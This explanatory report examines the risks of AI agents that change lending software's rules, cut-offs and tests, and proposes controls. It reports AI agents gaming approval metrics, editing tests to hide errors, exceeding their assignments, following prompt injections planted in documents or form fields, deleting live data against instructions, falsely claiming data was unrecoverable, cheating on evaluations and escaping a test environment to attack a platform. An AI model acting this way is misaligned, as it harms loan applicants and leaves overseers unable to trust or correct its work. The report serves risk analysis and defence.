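# Safety of AI agents that change credit decision and lending software

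## How automated lending software works and what an AI agent can change in it

Banks and other lenders use software to decide most applications for consumer credit. The central program is a decision engine, which applies a lender's scores and rules to an application and returns one of three results: approve, refuse, or refer to a person. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, traced credit scoring models back more than fifty years in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). By 1997, lenders used these models for credit cards, instalment loans, mortgages and small business credit.

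Until recently, only people wrote and adjusted this software, but AI agents can now do it too. An AI agent is a language-model system that plans steps and uses tools, such as a code editor or a rule editor, to complete a task. Here it edits decision logic, which is everything that determines the engine's result. This includes scores, rules, prices, data mappings, the tables that supply reasons for refusal, and cut-offs (the values at which a decision changes). A mistaken edit applies to every later applicant, so the safety of such changes is a different problem from the accuracy of any single loan decision.

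### One application, from form to decision

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month. It approves applicants who have a credit score of at least 640 and a debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a percentage of monthly income) of at most 43%. One applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,640 a month on her debts, so her ratio is 41%.

Her application begins as a form. The engine adds the lender's own records of her and requests a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects histories of borrowing and repayment. Some lenders also read bank transactions through open banking. Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Lending Policy Credit Risk* (2024) covers all four sources and the data that a lender should not use to assess credit risk. Software then condenses the records into attributes, such as the number of missed payments in the past two years. A data mapping links each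 incoming field to the attribute it feeds and specifies its unit. An agent that edits the mapping can change decisions without changing any rules. If the field for monthly income starts to receive annual income, her 41% becomes about 3.4%.

Next, a scoring model fitted to the performance of past loans estimates how likely the applicant is to default. Her score is 655. Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, who work at the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena and the credit bureau Experian, describe a typical engine in *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*. In that engine, the score covers early delinquency as well as default, and the lender fits a separate model for each kind of product. An agent could change the model's parameters (the weight given to each attribute), refit the model on different loans, or rewrite the code that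 computes an attribute.

Policy rules cover what the score leaves out. In the engine that Quirini and colleagues describe, one block checks affordability using ratios such as debt to income and, for mortgages, loan to value, while a set of yes-or-no rules checks for warning signs in the applicant's past conduct. Lenders often keep such rules in a table, where each row holds a condition and an outcome, and a cut-off is a single number in a cell. An agent can change the number, delete the row, or move it. If the engine stops at the first matching row, moving a row can change outcomes by itself. Fair4All Finance separates rules based on data analysis from rules based on expert judgement. An agent can test the first kind against past loans, but the reason for an expert's rule may not be recorded in any dataset the agent can read.

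For applicants who pass, the engine sets a price, often from a grid of score bands and loan terms. Quirini and colleagues describe an engine that also projects the loan's profit from repayments, recoveries after default and the cost of capital. FICO, which sells credit scores and decision software, says in *Four Ways Intelligent Decisioning Speeds Auto Financing Approvals* that a price change in older systems could mean hiring an outside vendor to rewrite code. Where the grid is an editable table, an agent can move the edge of a band and raise the interest rate for people the engine still approves, and approval counts would not reveal the change.

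The applicant with a credit score of 655 and a debt-to-income ratio of 41% passes both tests, so the engine approves her. If her ratio had been 45%, the engine would have refused her and taken an explanation from a reason table, which links each failed rule or weak attribute to a phrase such as "debt payments too high relative to income". US law requires a lender to give an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens the terms. The notice must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. An agent could edit the phrases or the links, or change a rule without updating the table.

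### Deciding cases, advising staff, changing the logic

"Agentic AI" in lending covers three different jobs. Some agents decide individual cases or carry out steps in them. Taktile, which sells decision software, gives the example in *Risk AI in action* of an agent that automates adjustments to a customer's credit limit. The used-car company Cars24 reports in *No Human in the Loop* that AI dials and analyses a quarter of the reference calls on loan files, and that people still take part in the rest.

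Other agents advise staff. Microsoft's credit team, which reviewed 2,500 credit requests by hand in the 2025 financial year, now receives a recommendation with the supporting data attached. Microsoft's *Credit Risk Agent* reports that the time per case fell from 45 minutes to one. One minute leaves little time to disagree with the recommendation, but a person still looks at each file.

An agent that changes decision logic edits a table, a mapping or a piece of code, which the engine then uses to make decisions. The agent may never see an applicant. This job has the widest reach because the engine gives the same answer to the same inputs every time. Lenders use engines for this consistency, but it also means that an error in a cut-off affects every applicant whose result it changes. The invented lender receives 10,000 applications a month, or about 330 a day, so a faulty rule that goes live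 on a Monday will have been applied to about 2,300 applications by the following Monday.

Agents that decide cases can also repeat errors, since the same model processes every file with the same instructions. But their mistakes tend to vary with the wording of the documents, so a reviewer who compares two similar files may notice different outcomes. When lending software contains a wrong rule, it applies the rule consistently and attaches a reason to each refusal, so the error becomes visible only when someone compares groups of applicants or compares the new logic with the old.

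A common piece of design advice is to have a language model interpret a written policy and turn it into fixed code, and to let the code alone make the decisions. Oracle's *Policy model in workflow agents* gives this advice for general business software rather than lending, and says the language model "should not be the runtime decision-maker". This seems right for credit, since two identical applicants should get identical answers. But the model can still misread the policy when it writes the code, and the engine will then apply that mistake to every applicant.

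### What vendors and lenders say agents already do

There appears to be no public field study of agents changing a lender's live credit rules. Most accounts come from companies that sell the tools, and outsiders cannot check their figures.

The most specific claims come from *Agentic AI in Decision Management*, by the decision software vendor ACTICO. ACTICO says its agents turn plain-language instructions into decision tables and rule flows, create the data models those tables need, search for gaps and unreachable rules, and write test cases. Based on customer pilots and internal benchmarks, it claims that turning business intent into executable logic takes up to 65% less time, and that tests and documentation take up to 90% less effort. It also says an expert must sign off every proposal before it reaches production. More importantly, the product uses the Model Context Protocol, an open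 standard for connecting language models to other software, so a lender can connect its decision model to a general-purpose assistant such as Claude or GitHub Copilot and edit credit rules with an agent that wasn't built for credit.

FICO advertises a similar product, a "Decision Agent" that writes decision strategies from policy documents, along with agents that monitor results, propose adjustments and "execute approved changes automatically". *Your Customer's AI Agents Are Coming*, published by FICO, describes a fictional scenario that the company demonstrated at its conference in May 2026. A monitoring agent found that average balances had fallen by $187 among customers with scores of 660 to 720. A second agent diagnosed the cause and designed an experiment with incentives, which a lending executive reviewed and approved. A third confirmed that the experiment had passed five policy gates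 and marked it ready for the whole portfolio. The human involvement was "one review, one adjustment, one tap". The scenario concerned incentives for existing customers, not the rules for approving new ones, and FICO does not explain what the five gates check.

Other vendors promise fewer capabilities or a later release. Provenir claimed in February 2026 that its platform recommends changes and cuts strategy testing from months to weeks or days. Experian (2026) announced agents for credit risk work, including "strategy execution", but only for early adopters later in the year. An agent from the software firm Rich Data Co works on models instead of rules, helping data scientists build and deploy them and supplying Python code, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Transforming credit decisions using generative AI with Rich Data Co and AWS*.

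Lenders have published very little about using AI agents to change their lending software. The nearest case is Arivo Acceptance, an American car lender. Bush reports in *Auto lenders look to agentic AI, 'vibe coding' in underwriting, compliance, collections* that a team of five there, mostly interns with no coding experience, builds software by describing what it wants to Claude or Microsoft Copilot. Cobalt Intelligence's *Auto Lenders Hand Underwriting and Collections to AI Agents* describes the results as internal tools, and neither article mentions the team changing credit rules. CNA reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that US examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, which suggests that supervisors do not yet have this information. *Cracking the Credit Code*, a summary from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm,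 says fully autonomous models "remain rare" among lenders that score people on unconventional data such as mobile-money records.

These tools are on sale, but their use on live credit rules remains undocumented. The lack of documentation is only weak evidence that nobody uses them this way, because a bank has little reason to publicise which software edited its cut-offs.

### Thresholds that keep moving, and logic that agents leave alone

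Some proposals go further than agents that suggest a change and wait. JurisTech's *Agentic AI in Credit Risk*, another vendor's account, makes the case for speed: a lender that relies on fixed rules or quarterly model updates may miss a risk until it appears in the delinquency reports. Kubam (2024), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous, Explainable, and Real-Time Credit Risk Decision-Making*, proposes a set of agents that decide applications and also keep shifting the standard by which they decide, with little human involvement. The system approves an applicant whose estimated probability of default lies below a threshold $\tau_t$, and it updates the threshold in each period $t$ from recent losses:

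$$\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \eta\,(\text{Loss}_t - \text{Loss}_{t-1})$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the threshold is 8%, $\eta$ is 0.5, and losses rise from 3% to 4%. The threshold then goes up to 8.5%, and an applicant with an 8.2% chance of default, whom the system refused last month, now gets a loan. The lender has loosened its standards because its losses increased. Adding up the steps makes the problem plainer, since the intermediate terms cancel and leave

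$$\tau_t = \tau_0 + \eta\,(\text{Loss}_t - \text{Loss}_0)$$

If $\eta$ is positive, higher losses lead the system to approve riskier loans, which cause higher losses. A negative $\eta$ would reverse the effect, but Kubam doesn't specify the sign, and step sizes like this are positive by convention. The formula probably contains a sign error, but a system that adjusts itself would follow it when making loans. Even with the sign corrected, this month's losses would reflect decisions made under thresholds the system no longer uses, because borrowers usually take months to default.

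Kubam reports 94.2% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for conventional machine learning, but does not give the size or origin of the test data. The paper suggests that someone could build such a system, but offers no real evidence that it would lend well.

Quirini and colleagues instead put the language model after the engine. The model retrieves passages from the bank's policies and the relevant law, checks the engine's decision against them and writes an explanation. In one example it attributes a refusal to a 33% instalment burden and a projected loss of €640. If it finds too little material to support an answer, it passes the case to a person. Because this layer "does not alter the original decision logic", a mistake in it can mislead an analyst about one applicant but cannot change the cut-off for later applicants. The separation may not last, because the paper ends with a plan to feed recurring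 mismatches back into rule thresholds and model calibration. It leaves open whether people or software would make those adjustments.

An intermediate design lets the AI experiment freely, but only away from live decisions. SAS's *Why controlled agentic creativity is risk management's new strategic strength* (2026) describes AI that challenges existing rules in a simulation, using thousands of scenarios and artificial data, while the production system runs unchanged. Most of the risk in an agent's proposal lies in the remaining step of moving a change that did well in simulation into production.

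### A proposed change, and the people who would normally handle it

Suppose a manager at the invented lender asks an agent to raise approvals without raising the default rate. The agent studies past loans and proposes changing only two numbers in the rule table, lowering the minimum credit score from 640 to 620 and the maximum debt-to-income ratio from 43% to 38%. This is a reasonable way to accept somewhat weaker credit histories while offsetting the added risk by requiring more income relative to debt.

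Under the new rules, people with scores from 620 to 639 and ratios of at most 38% would get loans. People with scores of 640 or more and ratios above 38% and up to 43% would no longer get them, including the applicant with a score of 655 and a ratio of 41%. Whether total approvals rise depends on how many people are in each group, which the lender can count by running past applications through the new rules. The manager's request did not specify which applicants should lose access to loans.

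In a bank, several people would ordinarily handle such a request, though titles and details vary. A product or portfolio manager asks for the change. Credit risk analysts work out the new cut-offs and estimate their effect, and developers or rule administrators build them into the engine. Validators who had no part in the design check the models and the evidence, and compliance staff check for discrimination and review the wording of refusals. A credit committee or the chief risk officer then approves the release. Bank Wiki's *Credit Decisioning & Scorecard Policy*, an anonymous sample policy for retail lending in New Zealand and Australia, follows this pattern in requiring validation before deployment and the chief risk officer's sign-off on any materially changed rule. It names no bank, so it shows how such a policy might be written but isn't evidence of any bank's practice.

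Software had begun to merge some of these jobs before agents arrived. FICO advertises that business staff can modify decision strategies "in minutes", and Taktile's software lets risk, product and operations staff revise rules while engineers keep control of data and permissions. FICO also claims, without mentioning an agent, that Banco Santa Cruz in the Dominican Republic cut its policy change cycle from 90 days to 2. An agent can merge the jobs further because it can analyse the past loans, pick the cut-offs, edit the table, write the tests and draft the document that the approver reads. If it misunderstands what "default rate" means in the lender's data, that mistake can affect all five tasks.

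## How changes to lending software go wrong

The agent proposes lowering the invented lender's cut-offs to a score of 620 and a ratio of 38%, which would change two numbers in one table. Even an edit this small can harm applicants in several ways. Some of these problems have existed for as long as lending software has, and others arise because an AI agent does the work. They also differ in how soon anyone would notice them, which can matter as much as how many people are affected each day.

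### Mistakes in the change itself

Suppose the lender's credit committee had described the change as "accept scores from 620, with a maximum ratio of 38%". The committee might mean that the tighter ratio applies only to the newly accepted applicants, with scores from 620 to 639, or that it applies to everyone. An agent that picks the second reading lowers the cap for the whole table, and the engine then refuses the applicant with a score of 655 and a ratio of 41%, whom the committee may never have meant to exclude. The code runs without an error, and if the agent also writes the tests, they pass because they are based on the same reading. The explanation in the refusal letter also looks plausible, because her ratio is above the new cap.

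A cruder mistake is to get the units wrong. The lender's engine stores ratios as percentages, so it holds the applicant's ratio as 41, not 0.41. An agent that doesn't check this may write the new cap as 0.38, which is how programmers often express 38%. The engine compares 41 with 0.38 and refuses her. It would now accept only people whose debt payments are at most 0.38% of their income, or about $15 for someone who earns $4,000 a month. Nearly everyone with a loan or a credit card would fail, so almost all of the day's applicants would get a refusal citing their debts, which is a separate problem under the law on refusal reasons.

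This error is easy to notice because approvals fall to almost nothing within hours. The opposite mistake is harder to spot. If the engine stored the ratio as 0.41 and the agent wrote the cap as 38, every applicant would pass the ratio test. Approvals would rise, as the manager had hoped, and the damage would appear months later, when borrowers who could not afford their loans began to miss payments.

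Missing values cause similar errors but affect fewer people. A credit bureau file sometimes lacks a figure for monthly debts, and the engine might refer such a case to a person. An agent that simplifies the code could replace the blank with a zero, so the applicant appears to have no debts and passes the ratio test. If the agent replaces a missing credit score with a zero, the engine rejects people whose only problem is a short borrowing history. Most files are complete, so neither error changes the lender's overall approval rate much.

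Lenders also reuse code across products. The function that adds up monthly debts for personal loans may also be used for credit cards. If an agent working on personal loans changes the function to count rent as a debt, debt-to-income ratios also rise for card applicants, and some exceed the cap for cards. The card team didn't request or test the change, but its engine starts declining applicants it would have accepted the week before. The agent's own tests would not catch this if they covered only personal loans.

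### Changes that pass the check and miss the purpose

The manager at the invented lender asked for more approvals without more defaults. An agent can improve both numbers without improving the lending. Suppose a lender calculates its approval rate as approvals divided by approvals plus refusals. If it approves 60 applications and refuses 40, the rate is 60%. If the agent then changes a rule so that ten of the refused applicants go to a person for review instead, they no longer count as refusals, and the rate rises to 60 out of 90, or 67%, although the lender approves no more loans. The ten applicants wait longer, probably for the same answer. The default rate is just as unsafe a target, because loans made in recent weeks have had little time to default and so look good under almost any cut-off.

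Automated tests, which check that known inputs give expected results, have a related weakness because the agent can edit them. The lender might keep a test in which an applicant with a score of 655 and a ratio of 41% must be approved. Once the cap drops to 38%, that test fails, and the agent is right to update it if the lender intended the new rule to refuse her. But an agent could make the same edit to hide a mistake, by changing the expected answer to whatever the software now produces. It could also narrow a test to exclude the cases that would fail. The approver sees every test pass either way. This is especially hard to detect with credit rules because almost every deliberate change alters some expected answers, so an edited test is not in itself a sign of misconduct.

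An agent can also go beyond its assignment. For example, an agent asked to draft a new cut-off might put the draft into live use, or "correct" a neighbouring rule that looks wrong. Applicants are then assessed under rules that nobody at the lender approved. Agents are especially likely to "correct" expert rules, because a rule without a visible reason can look like an error.

The remaining path is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads. An agent reads tickets, emails and policy documents to find out what to do, and its language model receives the operator's instructions and the contents of those documents as a single stream of text, so an attacker may be able to direct it. At a lender, an attacker might plant a sentence telling the agent to weaken a fraud check, and the agent would make the edit with its own valid login. The lender would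 lose money first. Applicants would suffer later if the lender tightened its other rules to recover the money.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage calculation

Two real cases, at Wells Fargo and Equifax, show how much harm ordinary software errors can do in lending. Neither involved an AI agent.

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used software to decide which borrowers in foreclosure qualified for a loan modification, a change to the mortgage terms that can let the borrower keep the home. The calculation included the attorneys' fees for the foreclosure. Errors in the formulas overstated those fees, so some borrowers who qualified appeared not to. The bank did not charge borrowers the inflated fees, so they had no incorrect bill to complain about.

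The bank disclosed the problem in August 2018, after an internal review. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had failed to grant modifications to about 625 customers who qualified, had foreclosed on about 400 of them, and had set aside $8 million for compensation. The bank said at the time that the error had lasted from 2010 to 2015. By November it had raised the count to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures and extended the period to April 2018, according to Fortune (2018).

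According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, Wells Fargo learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it did not reduce borrowers' chances of a loan modification. The bank tried to correct the fee calculation anyway, but in March 2018 it determined that the correction had not worked and that some borrowers were still missing out on modifications. Wells Fargo agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

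The final count was about 3,200 mortgage accounts with wrong outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, and about $77.2 million in compensation. That averages roughly $24,000 an account, which is little for someone who lost a home. The whole order carried a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion in redress, but those sums also covered car loans and deposit accounts (CFPB, 2022), so they don't show how much of the penalty was for the fee formula.

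The 3,200 accounts were spread over about seven years, or little more than one a day, so a chart of daily decisions would not have revealed the error at a bank of that size. The failed repair is perhaps more troubling, because staff found the defect, judged it harmless, and left it in place for more than four years. A person or agent who fixes a rule needs evidence that the decisions have changed as well as the code.

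The CFPB also described a data error in the same mortgage operation. From July 2013 to September 2018, the bank wrongly identified about 190 borrowers as deceased and so never assessed them for modifications that required no application. It agreed to pay them about $2.4 million. A sound eligibility rule would not have helped these borrowers, because the error excluded them before the bank applied the rule.

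### Equifax's fixed date

The error at Equifax, a large US credit bureau, lasted about three weeks and affected far more people. On 17 March 2022, the company changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores and the attributes used to produce them. Some models then calculated date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current date, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). One such attribute was whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card.

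The CFPB does not give the fixed date, but if it were, for example, a year in the past, the software would treat a missed payment from 30 months ago as 18 months old. An attribute that covers the past two years would then count that payment again, which could lower the score even if the scoring formulas were correct. Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes directly to customers, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. One edit on one server could therefore affect decisions at lenders that had not changed their own software.

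Equifax's own analysis found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 received scores at least 25 points too low. Under the invented lender's original minimum of 640, the applicant with a score of 655 would still pass after losing 10 points, but not after losing 25. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse credit offers. It also found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use, and called this an unfair practice.

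Equifax's public account was milder. In May 2022 the company said that the "vast majority" of scores had not shifted, in a statement printed in Inman's *Equifax coding issue possibly skews thousands of mortgage credit scores* (2022). By August, Equifax (2022) claimed this only for "the majority", and reported that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of at least 25 points. The CFPB's figure of 139,000 is lower, possibly because it counts only decreases. The mortgage company Freddie Mac had meanwhile warned its clients that about 12% of the scores released in the period might be incorrect. It attributed that figure to Equifax, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. Equifax says that it fixed the error on 6 April, but the CFPB found that it persisted until 8 April.

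Neither the CFPB nor Equifax explains how Equifax discovered the error. In June, Equifax's chief executive said the company had been working with customers on the effects for five or six weeks, so that work began in late April or May. Lenders had used the scores by then. Equifax also pointed out that a changed score does not always change a decision, but only a lender that had kept its inputs and rules could work out which decisions the error had changed.

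The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty on Equifax for the wrong scores and for its handling of consumers' disputes about their files. The CFPB's summary of the order, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), mentions no payments to people whose scores were wrong.

Another Equifax coding error in the same month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up it found 10,000 more, from a period that began in January 2020 or earlier. Bad data can remain after the code that produced it is fixed, so a lender that requested an uncorrected file that summer would still have received the duplicate.

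### What coding agents have done elsewhere

The evidence about agents comes from outside lending. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

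The agent's false statement about recovery deserves as much attention as the deletion. If an agent told a lender's staff that the old rule table was gone, they might stop looking for it, and the engine would keep deciding applications under the wrong rules while they rebuilt the table.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025, after it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error. It said that an engineer had broader access permissions than they should have had, that any developer tool could have caused the same problem, and that the interruption affected a single service in one part of China.

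Both explanations could be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon's argument is strongest as advice about prevention, because a company can narrow permissions more reliably than it can predict an agent's choices. It is weaker as an argument that the agent made no difference, because an engineer with the same excessive access might well have picked a less drastic repair.

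In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the measured performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating on tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator accepts every pass, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator discards the 20 tasks. A manager who reads that an agent's change "passed all tests" faces the same uncertainty, and perhaps nobody has checked for cheating.

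A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills left their assigned environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Because the agents had been working on hacking tasks, the incident is weak evidence about how often an agent with access to a rule table would do anything comparable.

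US bank regulators have started asking what prevents AI agents from exceeding their authority and how banks can shut them down, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The inquiries centre on cybersecurity, and the sources say regulators are still gathering information.

None of these cases provides an error rate that a lender could use. Incidents become public because something went badly wrong, and no one has counted the ordinary edits that the same agents completed without trouble. METR's result comes from demanding test tasks, where a model may be more likely to cheat than when changing two numbers. It still shows that a capable model can cheat on a test often enough to distort the result.

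### Old errors at a higher rate, and some newer ones

Misread instructions, wrong units, badly handled blanks and side effects in other products all existed before agents. Equifax's fixed date travelled through shared software in much the same way as the invented change to the debt function. Agents could make these errors more frequent even if they make fewer mistakes per change than people do. A rough count of the people affected in a year is

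$$W = n \times p \times a \times t$$

where $n$ is the number of changes, $p$ the share of them that are faulty, $a$ the number of people whom a faulty change affects each day, and $t$ the number of days before someone corrects it. At Wells Fargo, $a$ was little more than one and $t$ exceeded 2,500. At Equifax, $t$ was about 22 and $a$ was about 27,000, counting only people whose scores were at least 10 points too low.

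Agents most directly affect $n$. FICO claims that one bank cut its policy change cycle from 90 days to 2. FICO did not mention an agent, but the claim indicates the possible scale. A lender that made one change per cycle would go from about four changes a year to about 180. If 2% of changes were faulty, it would go from about one faulty change every twelve years to between three and four a year. An agent with half that error rate would still produce almost two a year.

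A lender does not have to make every change it could, and a small edit is easier to check than a large quarterly release. Agents might also reduce $p$, since they can compare the units of a thousand fields without the lapses in attention a person might have. Nobody appears to have published a value of $p$ for credit rules, whether people or agents write them, so it is unknown whether agents would cause more errors overall or fewer. But a lower error rate per change is not enough to make faster changes safe, because the total number of errors also depends on how many changes the lender makes.

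People also meet targets by the wrong means, weaken tests and exceed their assignments. An analyst can choose a period that makes the default rate look low, and a developer with a deadline can drop an inconvenient test. But dividing the work among several people gives a bank some protection, because a tester who reads the committee's sentence afresh may understand it differently from the developer and ask which meaning is right. When one agent does all of this work, there is no such second reading, and the bank's documents agree with one another because the same agent wrote them.

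The risk most likely to be new with AI agents is that they follow instructions hidden in documents. A fraudster can fool an employee with a forged request, but few employees would obey an order buried in a footnote of a supplier's manual. Conventional lending software cannot obey such an order because it does not interpret prose. It can have a similar weakness, in which an attacker types commands into a form field, but developers can largely prevent this by keeping data separate from commands. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two, so a lender has to assume that any text the agent reads could influence what it edits.

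## Limits on the agent and automatic checks on its changes

A lender needs to enforce limits on the agent with other software, so that a forbidden edit fails regardless of what the agent has read. Telling the agent what to leave alone is not enough to make it safe. Replit's agent ignored such an instruction, and text planted in a document can give an agent conflicting instructions.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's term for AI, is a framework for US bank examiners that covers such limits. It places no new requirements on banks. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank may document, in testable terms, which data and systems an agent can use. Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a "control failure" even when the result looks reasonable,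 for example when an agent asked to change one rule also correctly fixes a neighbouring one.

### What the agent can reach

Each agent should have its own login, because an agent that works under an employee's login gets all of that employee's permissions. Amazon blamed overly broad permissions for the interruption that its coding agent caused. With separate logins, the lender can also see which agent made an edit and shut off that agent without stopping the others. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC contemplates an inventory linking each use of AI to its owner, provider and permissions. The firm itself advises treating every agent that a vendor deploys as a separate use.

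The agent then works on a copy of the decision logic. It should have no direct or indirect write access to production, the live system that decides applications. If the lender's release software automatically puts every accepted file into production, an agent that can accept its own files can change live decisions. Test scripts can also give the agent access, since they sometimes contain the password to a live database.

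The agent needs some information about past applicants to design new cut-offs, but it rarely needs their names or account numbers. Masking replaces these details and keeps the rest of each record, though a person's income, postcode and application date may together still identify them. Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real applicants, reduces that risk but may lack the unusual cases that make rules fail, such as a record with no figure for monthly debts. The lender can add those cases by hand, along with applicants who fall exactly on a cut-off. The lender should also leave out free-text fields where it can, because an applicant could type an instruction to the agent into the box for an employer's name.

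*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank in which Claude Opus 4.8 read the files of actual corporate borrowers without anonymisation. The bank relied on encryption, processing within the EU and the hosting company's contractual promise not to train models on the data. These safeguards restrict the hosting company and outsiders, but they would protect the data less if an agent obeyed a planted instruction to copy a borrower's file into an email. Masking the data would at least limit what the email contained.

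The next limit is a list of the files and fields that the agent may edit. For the manager's request at the invented lender, the list needs only the cells for the minimum credit score and the maximum debt-to-income ratio in the personal loan table. The function that adds up monthly debts stays off the list so that the agent cannot accidentally change credit card decisions. The reason table stays off it too, so an agent that finds an outdated refusal phrase has to ask for wider access. Software outside the agent's control compares the files before and after the edit and rejects any change to something not on the list. An agent that finds a real error in another rule can therefore only report it. This restriction seems worth accepting, because a person can read the report before the correction affects any applicant.

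Finally, the agent submits a proposal that states every altered value. For the invented lender it might contain two rows:

| Field | Old value | New value | Unit | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum credit score | 640 | 620 | points | all personal loan applicants |
| Maximum debt-to-income ratio | 43 | 38 | percent | all personal loan applicants |

The last column shows who each change applies to, which the committee's sentence left unclear. A committee that wanted the tighter ratio only for people with scores from 620 to 639 would see "all personal loan applicants" in the second row and could object before the change went further. Separate software should extract the altered values from the files and reject any proposal that omits one. Otherwise the form contains only what the agent reports, which may be false, as it was at Replit.

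The proposal can also cite the policy sentence behind each value. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes eligibility rules from legal sources and attaches a source tag to each one. Software looks up the tag and stores the passage with the rule. If the tag is missing or invalid, the software searches for a passage with a similar meaning. For a lender, rejecting the rule seems safer, because the search could attach a plausible quotation from the credit policy to a rule that the agent invented. Even a valid tag proves only that the passage exists, so someone still has to compare the rule with the passage.

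### Tests that the agent cannot edit

One of the invented lender's tests checks that an applicant with a score of 655 and a ratio of 41% is approved. The new cap of 38% makes this test fail, and the agent has to handle the failure without editing the test. It can list the test in its proposal, with the old and new expected answers, and a validator can then accept or reject the new answer. Until the validator accepts it, the test keeps failing and the change goes no further.

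Write protection on the test files is not enough, because an agent might still edit the settings that determine which tests run or write logic that recognises a test case. For example, an agent that can read the lender's test could add a row approving applicants with a score of exactly 655 and a ratio of exactly 41%. The test would then pass even though the logic for everyone else was wrong. Hiding some test cases from the agent makes this harder. METR found that cheating could substantially change a model's measured performance, so a lender should not assume that its agent would never cheat.

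Permissions and logs need the same protection as tests. An agent that can edit permissions can add cells to its own list, and if it can also edit logs, it can delete the entry that records the change. The software that runs the agent should write the log, and the agent should not be able to change it.

A check can also lose its value without any cheating. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) presents a system that translates financial law into logical constraints, adds the facts of a case and tests whether the facts break the law. If the test misses a violation it should find, the system rewrites the constraints until the violation appears. This is a reasonable way to repair a bad translation, but the final agreement is weak evidence that the translation is right, because the system would have continued until it got that result. A lender that lets an agent revise a rule until the tests pass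 has the same problem, and needs to check the rule on other test cases that played no part in the revisions.

### Pre-approved ranges and small steps

Few lenders would want a committee to discuss every small adjustment, so a lender can approve a range of changes to a cut-off in advance and let the agent make them if the automatic checks pass. Suppose the invented lender lets the agent change the minimum score by up to 5 points at a time. The agent lowers the minimum from 640 to 635, then to 630, 625 and 620. Each change is within the limit, but the agent has made the full 20-point reduction without asking anyone.

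The lender therefore also needs a cumulative limit. If $c_0$ is the last cut-off that a person approved and $c_k$ is the cut-off after the agent's $k$-th change, the two limits might be

$$|c_k - c_{k-1}| \le 5 \quad \text{and} \quad |c_k - c_0| \le 10$$

The agent can now move the minimum to 635 and then to 630, but the software blocks the step to 625. The starting point $c_0$ has to stay fixed until a person approves a new one. If the lender instead measured the change from the value three months earlier, the agent could lower the minimum by 10 points every quarter and reach 600 within a year. With a fixed starting point, Kubam's self-adjusting threshold could also move only a short way before someone had to look at it.

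A cumulative limit does not stop an agent from moving a cut-off back and forth, which would give similar applicants different answers from one week to the next. A rate limit, such as one change a month, prevents this. It also limits $n$, the number of changes in the earlier estimate of people harmed. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists rate limits among the safeguards that banks should consider, along with restricted permissions and circuit breakers, which halt a process automatically when something goes wrong. All these limits should apply to the cut-off rather than to each agent, because two agents with separate allowances could move the same cut-off twice as far.

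Separate ranges can also permit combinations that nobody has considered. Suppose the lender approves any minimum score from 620 to 660 and any maximum ratio from 38% to 45%. People may have expected a lower minimum score to come with a lower maximum ratio, as in the manager's plan, but the ranges also allow a minimum score of 620 with a maximum ratio of 45%, the loosest combination. The lender can prevent this with a joint rule, such as requiring a maximum ratio of 38% whenever the minimum score is below 640.

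An agent may also be able to get the same result indirectly. Adding 20 points to everyone's score has the same effect on approvals as lowering the minimum by 20 points, but leaves the cut-off unchanged. Allowing the agent to edit only a short list of fields prevents some of these indirect changes. The lender can prevent more of them by using past applications to estimate how many decisions a change would alter, and limiting that number. Only people should be able to loosen these limits.

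### Checks on the rule table

Once a proposal is within the agent's limits, software can check it for mistakes. The simplest checks concern types and units. The invented lender stores ratios as percentages, so a cap of 0.38 is an error, but a check that accepts any number from 0 to 100 would miss it. An applicant can have a ratio of 0.38%, but no sensible lender would set its cap there. The permitted range for a cut-off therefore has to be narrower than the range of values that applicants can have. A check that accepts only caps from 20 to 60 would reject 0.38.

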